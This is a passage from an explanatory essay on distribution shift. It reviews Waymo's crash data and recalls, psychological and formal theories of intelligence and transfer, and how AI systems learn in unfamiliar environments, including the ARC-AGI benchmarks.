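In both analyses, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but the size of the difference depends on the comparison group. In San Francisco, the human injury crash rate is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its figures toward the districts where its cars drive and added unreported crashes. The data also come from different years. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about 76% below the human rate by IIHS's method and 90% below by Waymo's.

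The IIHS study also shows how little can be learned soon after a launch. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo's rate was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles.

Empty cars make the injury figures look better, since nobody inside can get hurt. About half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect across all US operators. Among comparable crashes, 28% of those with a driverless car caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. The driverless figure was 44% for occupied cars, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. They are unlikely to explain most of Waymo's overall advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

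Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo took part in the study.

### Floodwater, snow and school buses

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be impassable, and its software slowed the car but still drove it into the water, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Manufacturers write these reports themselves and file them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

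As an immediate remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, changing its maps and weather rules to keep them off faster roads at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding. This made a repeat less likely but did not make the cars better at handling floodwater. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

Much less evidence exists about snow, because the cities in Waymo's crash analysis get so little of it. The record includes rain, but only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, and nobody has published how many miles the cars drove in those conditions.

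Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software change. US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software also had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle, and the car drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The rule against blocking had not caused this problem before the new predictions, which in effect created a distribution shift inside the car.

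Waymo received 12 citations for this behavior, which caused no collisions, and updated all the affected cars that November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations under review came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Closed freeways and police at the roadside

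Construction closures are hard for a car with a detailed map, because a lane shown as open on the map may have workers in it. In April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

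Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and made remote staff better able to help cars that entered a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on June 25. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

That week, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard" and noted that they had continued after corrections made in response to the May incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway driving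 nationwide.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

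Driverless cars can also obstruct emergency crews without crashing. A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today, an unofficial copy of an article in The Verge. A more serious failure occurred in 2023, when a car from the operator Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October.

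### Safer on average, worse in some situations

A low average crash rate can hide a high rate in unusual situations. Suppose a driverless car has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary streets and 20 per million in situations such as closures, while people have 3.8 in both. If one mile in a thousand is unusual, the car's average is

0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.62,

which is 84% lower than the human average, even though the car is five times as dangerous as a person in the unusual situations. If such situations made up more than about 16% of its miles, it would be worse than people overall. These numbers are invented, but they show why an average from one mix of roads may not hold for another.

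People and driverless cars also tend to fail for different reasons. Drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone often crash in situations they know how to handle, and a computer has none of those problems. But a sober, attentive driver understands why cones are set across a lane, even in an arrangement they have never seen. The average human crash rate includes bad drivers, which is one reason Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a driverless car safe.

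Cars running the same software are also likely to make the same mistake, as the seven cars did on May 18, whereas when one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well get it right. But a correction can reach every car in a fleet quickly, as with the June update, which took two weeks.

The crash statistics and the freeway ban are compatible. Waymo's 82% figure comes from surface streets, so it does not measure how its cars handle freeway closures. Even an analysis that included freeways would have missed these incidents, because none led to a reported collision or injury. The incidents also do not show that Waymo's cars crash more often than people do, on freeways or elsewhere. After the IIHS study came out in July, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association argued that regulators should judge the technology on millions of miles of data and not on a single viral video, Smart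 Cities Dive reported. That is a good argument about average safety, but the DMV was responding to a specific failure that had returned after a repair.

To measure how often that failure happens, regulators would need to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly as well as how many they had entered. A car with a one in 1,000 chance of entering a closed lane could easily handle several hundred closures without a mistake. Regulators would need to see about 3,000 handled correctly in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, and the result would apply only to closures like the ones in the test.

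## What do theories of intelligence say about transfer?

Drivers can usually make sense of a road closure unlike any they have seen before, so it is natural to compare machines that can't with people. But getting better at one task often does little to improve a person's ability at another. Theories of intelligence try to explain how both can be true, and several imply predictions about machines.

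### How far do people's skills transfer?

Schools once taught Latin and mathematics partly to strengthen students' memory and reasoning in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice on one task improves performance on others. They trained people on a narrow task, such as marking every word on a page that contained both an e and an s, and measured their performance on similar tasks before and after.

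In another of their experiments, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. All but one improved more at judging rectangles than at judging other shapes of similar size. Even judgments of neighboring sizes could behave like separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimeters for areas of 41 square centimeters and 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single jump like that could be luck, but chance could not explain the jumps in four of the six sets of guesses the pair analyzed.

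Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks share identical elements. For example, someone who remembers what a rectangle of 49 square centimeters looks like can use that memory to estimate the areas of both rectangles and triangles. If they were right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare, as *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out.

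Strong chess players are more intelligent than average. Some researchers have claimed that chess lessons make children better at other subjects, but clever children may also be more likely to keep playing. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined experiments on chess, music and working memory training, which is practice at holding information in mind. The effects were small to moderate, and smaller in higher-quality experiments.

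*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) later covered more kinds of training and nearly 22,000 participants. The table gives some of its results for far transfer, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would equal about two points on an IQ test. The results in the last column come only from studies with an active control group, which did another activity instead of nothing, and are corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

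| Training | All studies | Active controls, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (adults) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Music (children) | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess (children) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Video games with exercise (older adults) | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The corrected chess figure comes from only three samples, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the others. Near transfer did occur, even with active controls.

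Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued against estimating a single effect for far transfer because "far" can mean many things. They described nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. Six concern the context, which can differ in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and format (such as speech or writing). The other three are the kind of skill, the kind of improvement, and how much the learner has to remember without a prompt. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but no evidence either way for many others.

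Gobet and Sala checked whether some kinds of training worked better than others, and found that chance could account for all the variation. That justifies using a single average for the programs they studied, but not for schooling or job training, which they did not include.

The nine dimensions also help describe transfer in machines. For a robot that folds shirts, working in an unfamiliar bedroom changes the place and little else. A language model asked to add in base 9 gets the new rule in its instructions, whereas a driverless car at a closed ramp has to detect on its own that the usual rule no longer holds.

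In one trial, adults aged 65 and over who practiced detecting objects quickly had a 25% lower rate of dementia diagnosis over 20 years, according to NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026). The trial's two other kinds of training showed no such link. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) reports that the lower rate was in people who also had follow-up sessions one to three years later. Even if the training caused the difference, this would not contradict the other results on brain training, because a diagnosis is a health outcome and not a test of an unrelated skill.

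People can still do well at new tasks when their old skills don't transfer. A child whose chess practice doesn't help with algebra, for example, can still learn algebra. People may be adaptable more because they learn new skills quickly than because their old skills transfer.

### Fluid and crystallized ability

The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished between crystallized and fluid ability. *Crystallized* ability is accumulated knowledge and skill, such as knowing that seven eights are 56. *Fluid* ability is the capacity to reason through a problem that stored knowledge does not solve, such as finding the rule behind an odd sequence of shapes. Applied to distribution shift, the theory implies that crystallized skill will remain effective while conditions resemble those in which the learner acquired it, and that performance will depend on fluid ability once they no longer do.

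Cattell's distinction became part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern IQ tests. The theory arranges abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

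GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. General knowledge accounted for only one point of the increase, rising from 8 to 9. On-the-spot reasoning, the closest of the ten abilities to fluid ability, rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A model that can't store them can adjust to new conditions during a session, but has to start again in the next one.

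*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that breadth in this definition means coverage of many domains, not transfer to new conditions. A system could score 90 points with no on-the-spot reasoning. One strength of the definition is that psychologists had settled the list of abilities before the argument about AI began, so developers cannot pick the ones that suit their system. Another is that Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can write new questions.

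A deeper problem is that psychologists validated these tests on people. Someone who does well on one reasoning test usually does well on others, so researchers can use a short test to predict abilities it doesn't measure directly. Giving the same test to a machine is itself a distribution shift, because machines may not have the same pattern of strengths.

The total also doesn't show how uneven the scores are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because an extreme weakness in one usually impairs a person's overall functioning. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them, would give a total of zero, because at least one of the scores is zero.

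### What people may know from birth

Fast learning requires some prior knowledge. Core knowledge, a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, holds that people are born with a few assumptions about the world, most of which they share with other animals. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) lists four groups of these assumptions: objects hold together, persist and affect each other only by contact; some things are agents that pursue goals; small numbers can be added, subtracted and compared; and space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

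These assumptions would explain why people cope with so many changes. For example, a cup in a stranger's kitchen is still solid, and it is still there when a box hides it. They would also explain where people do badly. Given a few points on a map, people quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The skill largely disappears when only the goal changes, much as GPT-4's skill at arithmetic did in base 9.

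Chollet argues that general AI systems should have people's innate assumptions built in, because no learner can generalize without some assumptions. He acknowledges that psychologists have not settled exactly which assumptions are innate. Learners do need some assumptions, but that doesn't mean these have to be built in. A machine might be able to learn them all from data.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue that a human-like learner needs causal models that explain what it sees, and intuitive theories of physics and psychology to build on. It also needs *compositionality*, the ability to recombine parts it already knows, so that a robot that can rotate a carrot and move a banana can also rotate the banana. Finally, it needs to learn how to learn, so that each task makes the next one quicker to learn.

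This view implies that systems built only to recognize patterns will fail when a familiar correlation breaks or familiar parts appear in a new combination. Lake and colleagues expected that engineers would have to go beyond the methods of the time by combining neural networks with more structured models. But a large enough network might acquire that structure without anyone designing it. Richens and Everitt's theorem is compatible with both positions, since it shows that a sufficiently robust agent must contain causal information but not how the agent acquires it.

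### Bodies and surroundings

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get computers to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution has refined them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and only seems harder. This suggests that machines will be able to apply reasoning to new problems well before they can apply physical skills in new rooms.

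Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, argued around 1990 that robots should respond directly to what they sense instead of planning with a detailed internal model, because the world itself is always up to date. CuriousBot's graph of a room is the kind of model he wanted to avoid, since it can still show an object in its old place after the arm has knocked it aside.

The psychologist James Gibson thought that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there, and he called these possibilities *affordances*. For example, a ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but an obstacle for a toddler. If Gibson was right, a skill depends on the body as well as the place, so fitting a robot with a longer arm changes the task even when the room stays the same.

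These ideas explain movement better than they explain mathematics, where a body seems to add little. A supporter could reply that children first learn about number and space by handling things, but that doesn't mean a machine has to. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of their definition because they want to measure the mind and not "its actuators or sensors". Brooks and Gibson would not have accepted that mind and body can be separated so neatly.

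### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet begins his own theory by criticizing benchmarks, because developers can get a high score on a known task by building in knowledge of it or by training on enormous amounts of data. He gives the example of a program that stores every situation it meets together with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, although it can barely generalize.

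For a person, skill at chess is a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess computer's skill doesn't support the same inference, because engineers may have supplied it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the test is from the practice. In simplified form, a task contributes

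skill × G / (P + E),

where G is the generalization difficulty, P the prior knowledge and E the experience. The full formula averages this over many tasks and courses of practice, and gives valuable tasks more weight.

Chollet measures all three quantities against S, the shortest program that does the task well enough. Write H(S) for its length, L for the learner as it was before any practice, and H(S | L) for the length of the shortest program that could produce S with L as its input. Then

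P = [H(S) − H(S | L)] / H(S),

which is the share of the solution that the learner had from the start. If T is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice, then

G = H(S | T, L) / H(S),

the share of the solution that is still missing from both T and the learner's starting state.

Suppose a learner sees the number −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". A short rule, "true if above zero", fits both. If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right. Generalization difficulty is zero when the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works in the test, and greater than zero when that rule has to change, as with the cows on the beach.

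Experience, E, is the relevant new information the learner receives during practice, also relative to H(S). Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it comes up.

Take two learners that both score 90% at a new game. Each began with a fifth of the solution, so P = 0.2, and the test is equally far from practice for both, with G = 0.5. Every practice game offers 3% of the information in the solution. The fast learner needs 10 games, so E = 0.3. The slow one has to meet everything ten times and needs 100 games, so E = 3.0. The fast learner's result is

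0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.90,

and the slow learner's is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.0) ≈ 0.14.

An ordinary benchmark would rank the two learners equal. The fast learner needed a tenth of the practice but scores only about six times as high on this measure, because it also counts prior knowledge, which was the same for both.

A program whose author wrote the solution into it would also score 90% without practice. But it would have nothing left to work out, so both G and the program's result would be zero.

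On Chollet's theory, a high score by itself gives no reason to expect a skill to keep working when conditions change. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition. He also agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the task done, as when a warehouse owner needs a robot to pick up boxes and has no reason to care how efficiently it learned.

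### Performance in every possible environment

Twelve years earlier, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They took "wide" literally and included every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward in it cannot exceed 1. For an agent π, their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

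The sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count most, so agents score higher if they prefer simple explanations.

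Distribution shift is part of this definition because it doesn't single out any environment as the training one. Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, as an example. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low, below that of a simple program that records which actions have led to reward.

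The game players rank differently under the two definitions. Suppose each learner plays 1,000 games worth up to 0.001 each and scores nothing until it finishes practicing.

| Player | Score after practice | Practice games | Chollet's ratio | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 90% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Slow learner | 90% | 100 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Program with the solution built in | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

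A fast learner also scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, but only because it has more time to collect reward. The measure doesn't penalize built-in knowledge, but an agent can't score high by relying on it, because this game is only one of infinitely many environments the measure covers.

They reject the idea that intelligence should depend on the resources a system uses. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. This argument concerns brain size and computing power, and Chollet's formula counts neither. The two sides' views on learning from little data are closer than their formulas suggest.

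Legg and Hutter disagree more sharply with Chollet about human intelligence. They regard a human-centered test as biased, and concede that people might not score very highly on the test they propose. Chollet rejects a single scale for all minds. He argues that human intelligence is specialized, since people reason well about two-dimensional space, less well about three dimensions and hardly at all about four. Anyone measuring intelligence therefore has to specify which tasks matter.

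No one can calculate Υ for a real system because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter admit this, and they also admit that the ranking of two agents can depend on which basic computer one uses to measure the length of descriptions. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original definition as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and tries to develop a testable version.

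### Does pretraining count as experience?

Generalist's robot model can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, but the company also has more than half a million hours (57 years) of recordings to train on. Any judgment of how efficiently current models learn depends on how one counts the training that came before the test.

What a model learned in pretraining counts as prior knowledge if measurement starts when the model first meets a task, and as experience if measurement starts with pretraining. Both terms are in the denominator of Chollet's formula, but they are counted differently. A fact counts only once as prior knowledge, however long the model took to learn it, but as experience it counts every time the model encountered it without learning it. A slow learner therefore scores higher if its slow learning happened before measurement started.

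In either case, only relevant information counts. A trillion words about history and cooking give a model almost no information about an unfamiliar puzzle, so a huge training set is not a handicap unless it contained the solution or many similar tasks.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from a foundation that Chollet co-founded, gives a reason to suspect that it sometimes does. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle from an earlier test in the series, in which numbers stand for colors. Its reasoning used the right colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the color code. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on so many puzzles of this type, deliberately or not, that they have little left to work out. The color code alone doesn't prove this, because a model could have learned it from the published examples without practicing on millions of others.

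Pretraining could also be the machine counterpart of evolution, though the analogy is only partly right. A child's practice time doesn't include the history of the species, so if pretraining is like evolution, a fair comparison would start at the first demonstration for both child and machine. But Chollet notes that evolution can pass on very little information, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time, such as the persistence of objects. Pretraining also supplies languages, computer code and worked answers to exams, all of which a person has to learn. It combines what people get from evolution, childhood and school, and there is no agreed way to divide it among them.

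### Which predictions have held up?

Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that skills transfer between tasks that share elements fits machines well. GPT-4 added better in base 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, which is closer to ordinary arithmetic. But the theory is hard to prove wrong, because whenever a skill transfers, someone can probably find an element that the two tasks share. CLIP's results on drawings are better evidence, since the researchers chose which pictures to remove from its training before they measured the drop in performance.

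Lake and colleagues were right that new combinations would be a particular weakness. Small language models failed on the one pair of letter operations missing from their training, and π0.5 did badly when researchers swapped its skills and objects. A model designed to keep skills and objects separate did far better, which supports Lake and colleagues' case for built-in structure. But broader training has also helped without such a design, since the later π0.7 often succeeded at new pairings of task and robot.

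Moravec's observation still held in 2026. In the fall, Claude helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while one of the better household robots left nearly half its jobs unfinished in unfamiliar homes. His explanation is less certain. Sunday's laundry robot became far more reliable in new settings when the company added recordings of household work, so a shortage of data may account for much of the gap. Both explanations could be true, since people rarely write down skills they perform without thinking.

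The evidence goes against the strongest embodied view, that knowledge gained without a body is of little use to a robot. Robot policies now start from models trained on web pictures and text, and π0.5 got worse at handling unfamiliar objects when its training left out such data. But it got much worse without recordings from other robots, as Gibson might have expected. π0.7 changed its grip when it folded shirts with larger arms, so some skills can adapt to a new body.

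Chollet's description of deep learning has held up less well than his definition of intelligence. In 2019 he compared deep learning models to his lookup program and said they had little ability to go beyond dense training data, although he allowed that later methods might do better. Later methods have done better, producing a proof of an open problem, which could not have come from looking up the nearest stored answer.

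*ARC-AGI-3* offers a revised account, in which models reason well only where they have plenty of background knowledge and an exact way to check their answers. Mathematics has both, so the proofs of 2026 fit this account. The paper overstates the contrast with people when it adds that human reasoning is not limited by domain knowledge in this way. People can work out simple unfamiliar games without training, but a century of research on transfer has found that much of their skill is tied to the material they learned it on.

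The central claims of the two formal theories can't be tested as stated, because nobody can compute the quantities in them and companies seldom disclose their training data. Researchers can control only some of what the formulas include. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, for example, counts the moves a system needs in a game it hasn't played before, which measures experience within the game but not before it. The best score in the standard set-up rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The move count doesn't show whether newer models learned more from each move or trained on more games of that kind.

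## Can a system learn an unfamiliar environment while acting in it?

A person who opens an unfamiliar video game with no instructions will usually press a button to see what it does. If a square moves left, they try the next button. Within a few minutes they know several rules and have a guess about how to win. Most of the systems described so far finished learning before deployment, so they had to handle changed conditions with what they already knew.

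Unlike the cow classifier, which got unlabeled photographs from the new region, an agent sees the result of each action it takes. Each action therefore gives it a complete example of what was there, what it did and what happened next. Each action is also an intervention, which a learner needs to separate causes from associations. The agent must then store what it learned in the model's *weights* (the adjustable numbers that training sets), in the text that the model is currently reading, or in files outside the model.

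### Changing the weights during use

*Test-time training* continues a model's training after people have started using it. Take a puzzle that comes with three solved examples and a fourth that the model has to solve. The system hides the answer to one solved example, and the model predicts it from the other two. If L(θ) is the error of that prediction with weights θ, the system moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it:

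θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) shows how the error changes with each weight and η sets the size of the step. It repeats this for the other examples, and for rotated and mirrored copies of the puzzle. A square grid has eight such versions, so three examples become 24. After enough steps, the adjusted model attempts the fourth example. In a game, the system can learn from its own moves instead, by training the model to predict the next picture from the current picture and the move.

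Vakde did all of the training this way in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. A small network started with random weights and learned from the solved examples in both the practice puzzles and the test puzzles. It also learned a separate list of numbers to identify each puzzle. After an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card, it solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test described below.

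The method depends on a training error that tracks success at the task. Wang and colleagues point out that this error may have little to do with accuracy on the actual task. For example, a robot could get better at predicting its next camera image by learning the wallpaper pattern, without getting better at holding a cup.

### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn

New training can also erase old skills. Suppose a model has a single weight w, an old task needs w = 1, a new task needs w = 3, and the error on each task is the squared distance between w and the value that task needs. Training on the new task alone moves w to 3, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 4. A real network has so many weights that some setting of them would often suit both tasks. But the error on the new task doesn't depend on the old one, so training on it doesn't favor settings that suit both.

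Training a neural network on a new task can make it lose what it learned before, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add one to other digits, then taught it to add two. It quickly stopped getting the first sums right.

Developers can preserve old skills by mixing old examples into the new training, as they did when they trained π0.5 on 800 ordinary runs along with the altered ones. This requires storing the old data and training for longer. They can also discard the adjusted weights after each puzzle, which preserves the old skills but loses the new one.

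A network that trains for long enough can become worse at learning anything new, a problem known as *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of ImageNet categories after another. With standard training methods, the networks learned later tasks worse and worse, until they did no better than a shallow network. One cause involves units, found in many networks, that output zero whenever their input is below a threshold. If the weights drift until a unit outputs zero for every example, the error no longer depends on that unit's incoming weights, so training cannot reactivate it.

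Dohare and colleagues preserved plasticity by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. They argued that only methods that keep adding variety in this way work indefinitely. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that plasticity loss has several independent causes. They got good results on a range of tasks without resets, by rescaling the signals within each layer and steadily shrinking the weights, so random resets may not be the only cure.

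Forgetting and loss of plasticity matter little to a system that adjusts a fresh copy of its model for each puzzle, but they would matter to a household robot that kept training for years.

### Learning from the context

A language model's *context* is everything it reads before it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any examples. The model can learn from its context without any change to its weights. Its output depends on the whole context, so a new example can change its behavior at once. For instance, 16 worked examples helped GPT-4 add in base 9. In a game, software adds each move and its result to the context, and the model reads that record before choosing its next move.

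The weights stay the same, so the model keeps its old skills. The main drawback is the space the input takes up. If each turn adds 4,000 tokens, the input at turn 100 is 400,000 tokens long, and a model that reread everything each time would process about 20 million tokens over the game. Storing intermediate results avoids most of the rereading but uses memory. Once the context is full, the software has to drop or summarize some of it. The model loses everything it learned in the session when the session ends.

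### Notes and programs outside the model

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that guesses at a game's rules and tests each guess with a few moves. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. When its context runs out, the agent continues in a new one with the same files. Its weights are not trained on the test games.

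The record can also be a working program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* introduces Schema, a system in which a language model writes the rules of a game as code. This code is a world model that a person can read. The system compares the program's predictions with what happened on earlier moves, and the language model revises the code where they differ. It can then test plans in the program before making a real move.

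A false rule in the file will mislead the agent on every later turn unless something tests it. Correct rules help only if the agent looks them up, and notes take up some of the context because the model has to reread them before they can affect a decision.

### From fixed puzzles to interactive games

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. Each puzzle is different and shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The winning entry in the 2020 contest scored 20%. Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold over the next few years, but the best score in early 2024 was only about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Later that year, a system using test-time training scored 53.5%.

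The second version, from March 2025, has the same format but takes people about 300 seconds a puzzle instead of 30. The best entry in that year's contest, which combined test-time training with practice on artificial puzzles, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the year's main trend as the *refinement loop*, in which a system uses feedback to repeatedly improve its solution to a puzzle, by refining either a program or a network's weights.

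Program search can solve some of these puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles this way, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% offline on hidden puzzles, EconoTimes reported in *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

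In all of these puzzles, the test taker receives the evidence at the start, but in ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the test taker has to find it. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. It can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the agent learned in earlier ones.

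The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and goals. They also tried to make every game different. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

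The score depends on the number of actions. Let h be the human baseline for a level, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and let a be the number the agent took. The level score is

(h / a)²,

so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The official test stops an agent at five times the baseline, which makes 4% the lowest score for a completed level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus that can offset a slow level elsewhere, but no game can score more than 100%.

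Reasoning and running code do not count as actions, so a system can use any amount of computation on a move, or simulate thousands of moves in its own program, without lowering its score.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. An agent could score 0.5% if it matched people on the first of five levels in one game out of 13 and failed every other level. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs and attributed the low scores to three recurring kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

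### What the test software threw away

A model's *harness* is the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In July 2026, OpenAI found that much of the confusion shown by its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from ARC Prize's harness. The model had scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the easier public ones.

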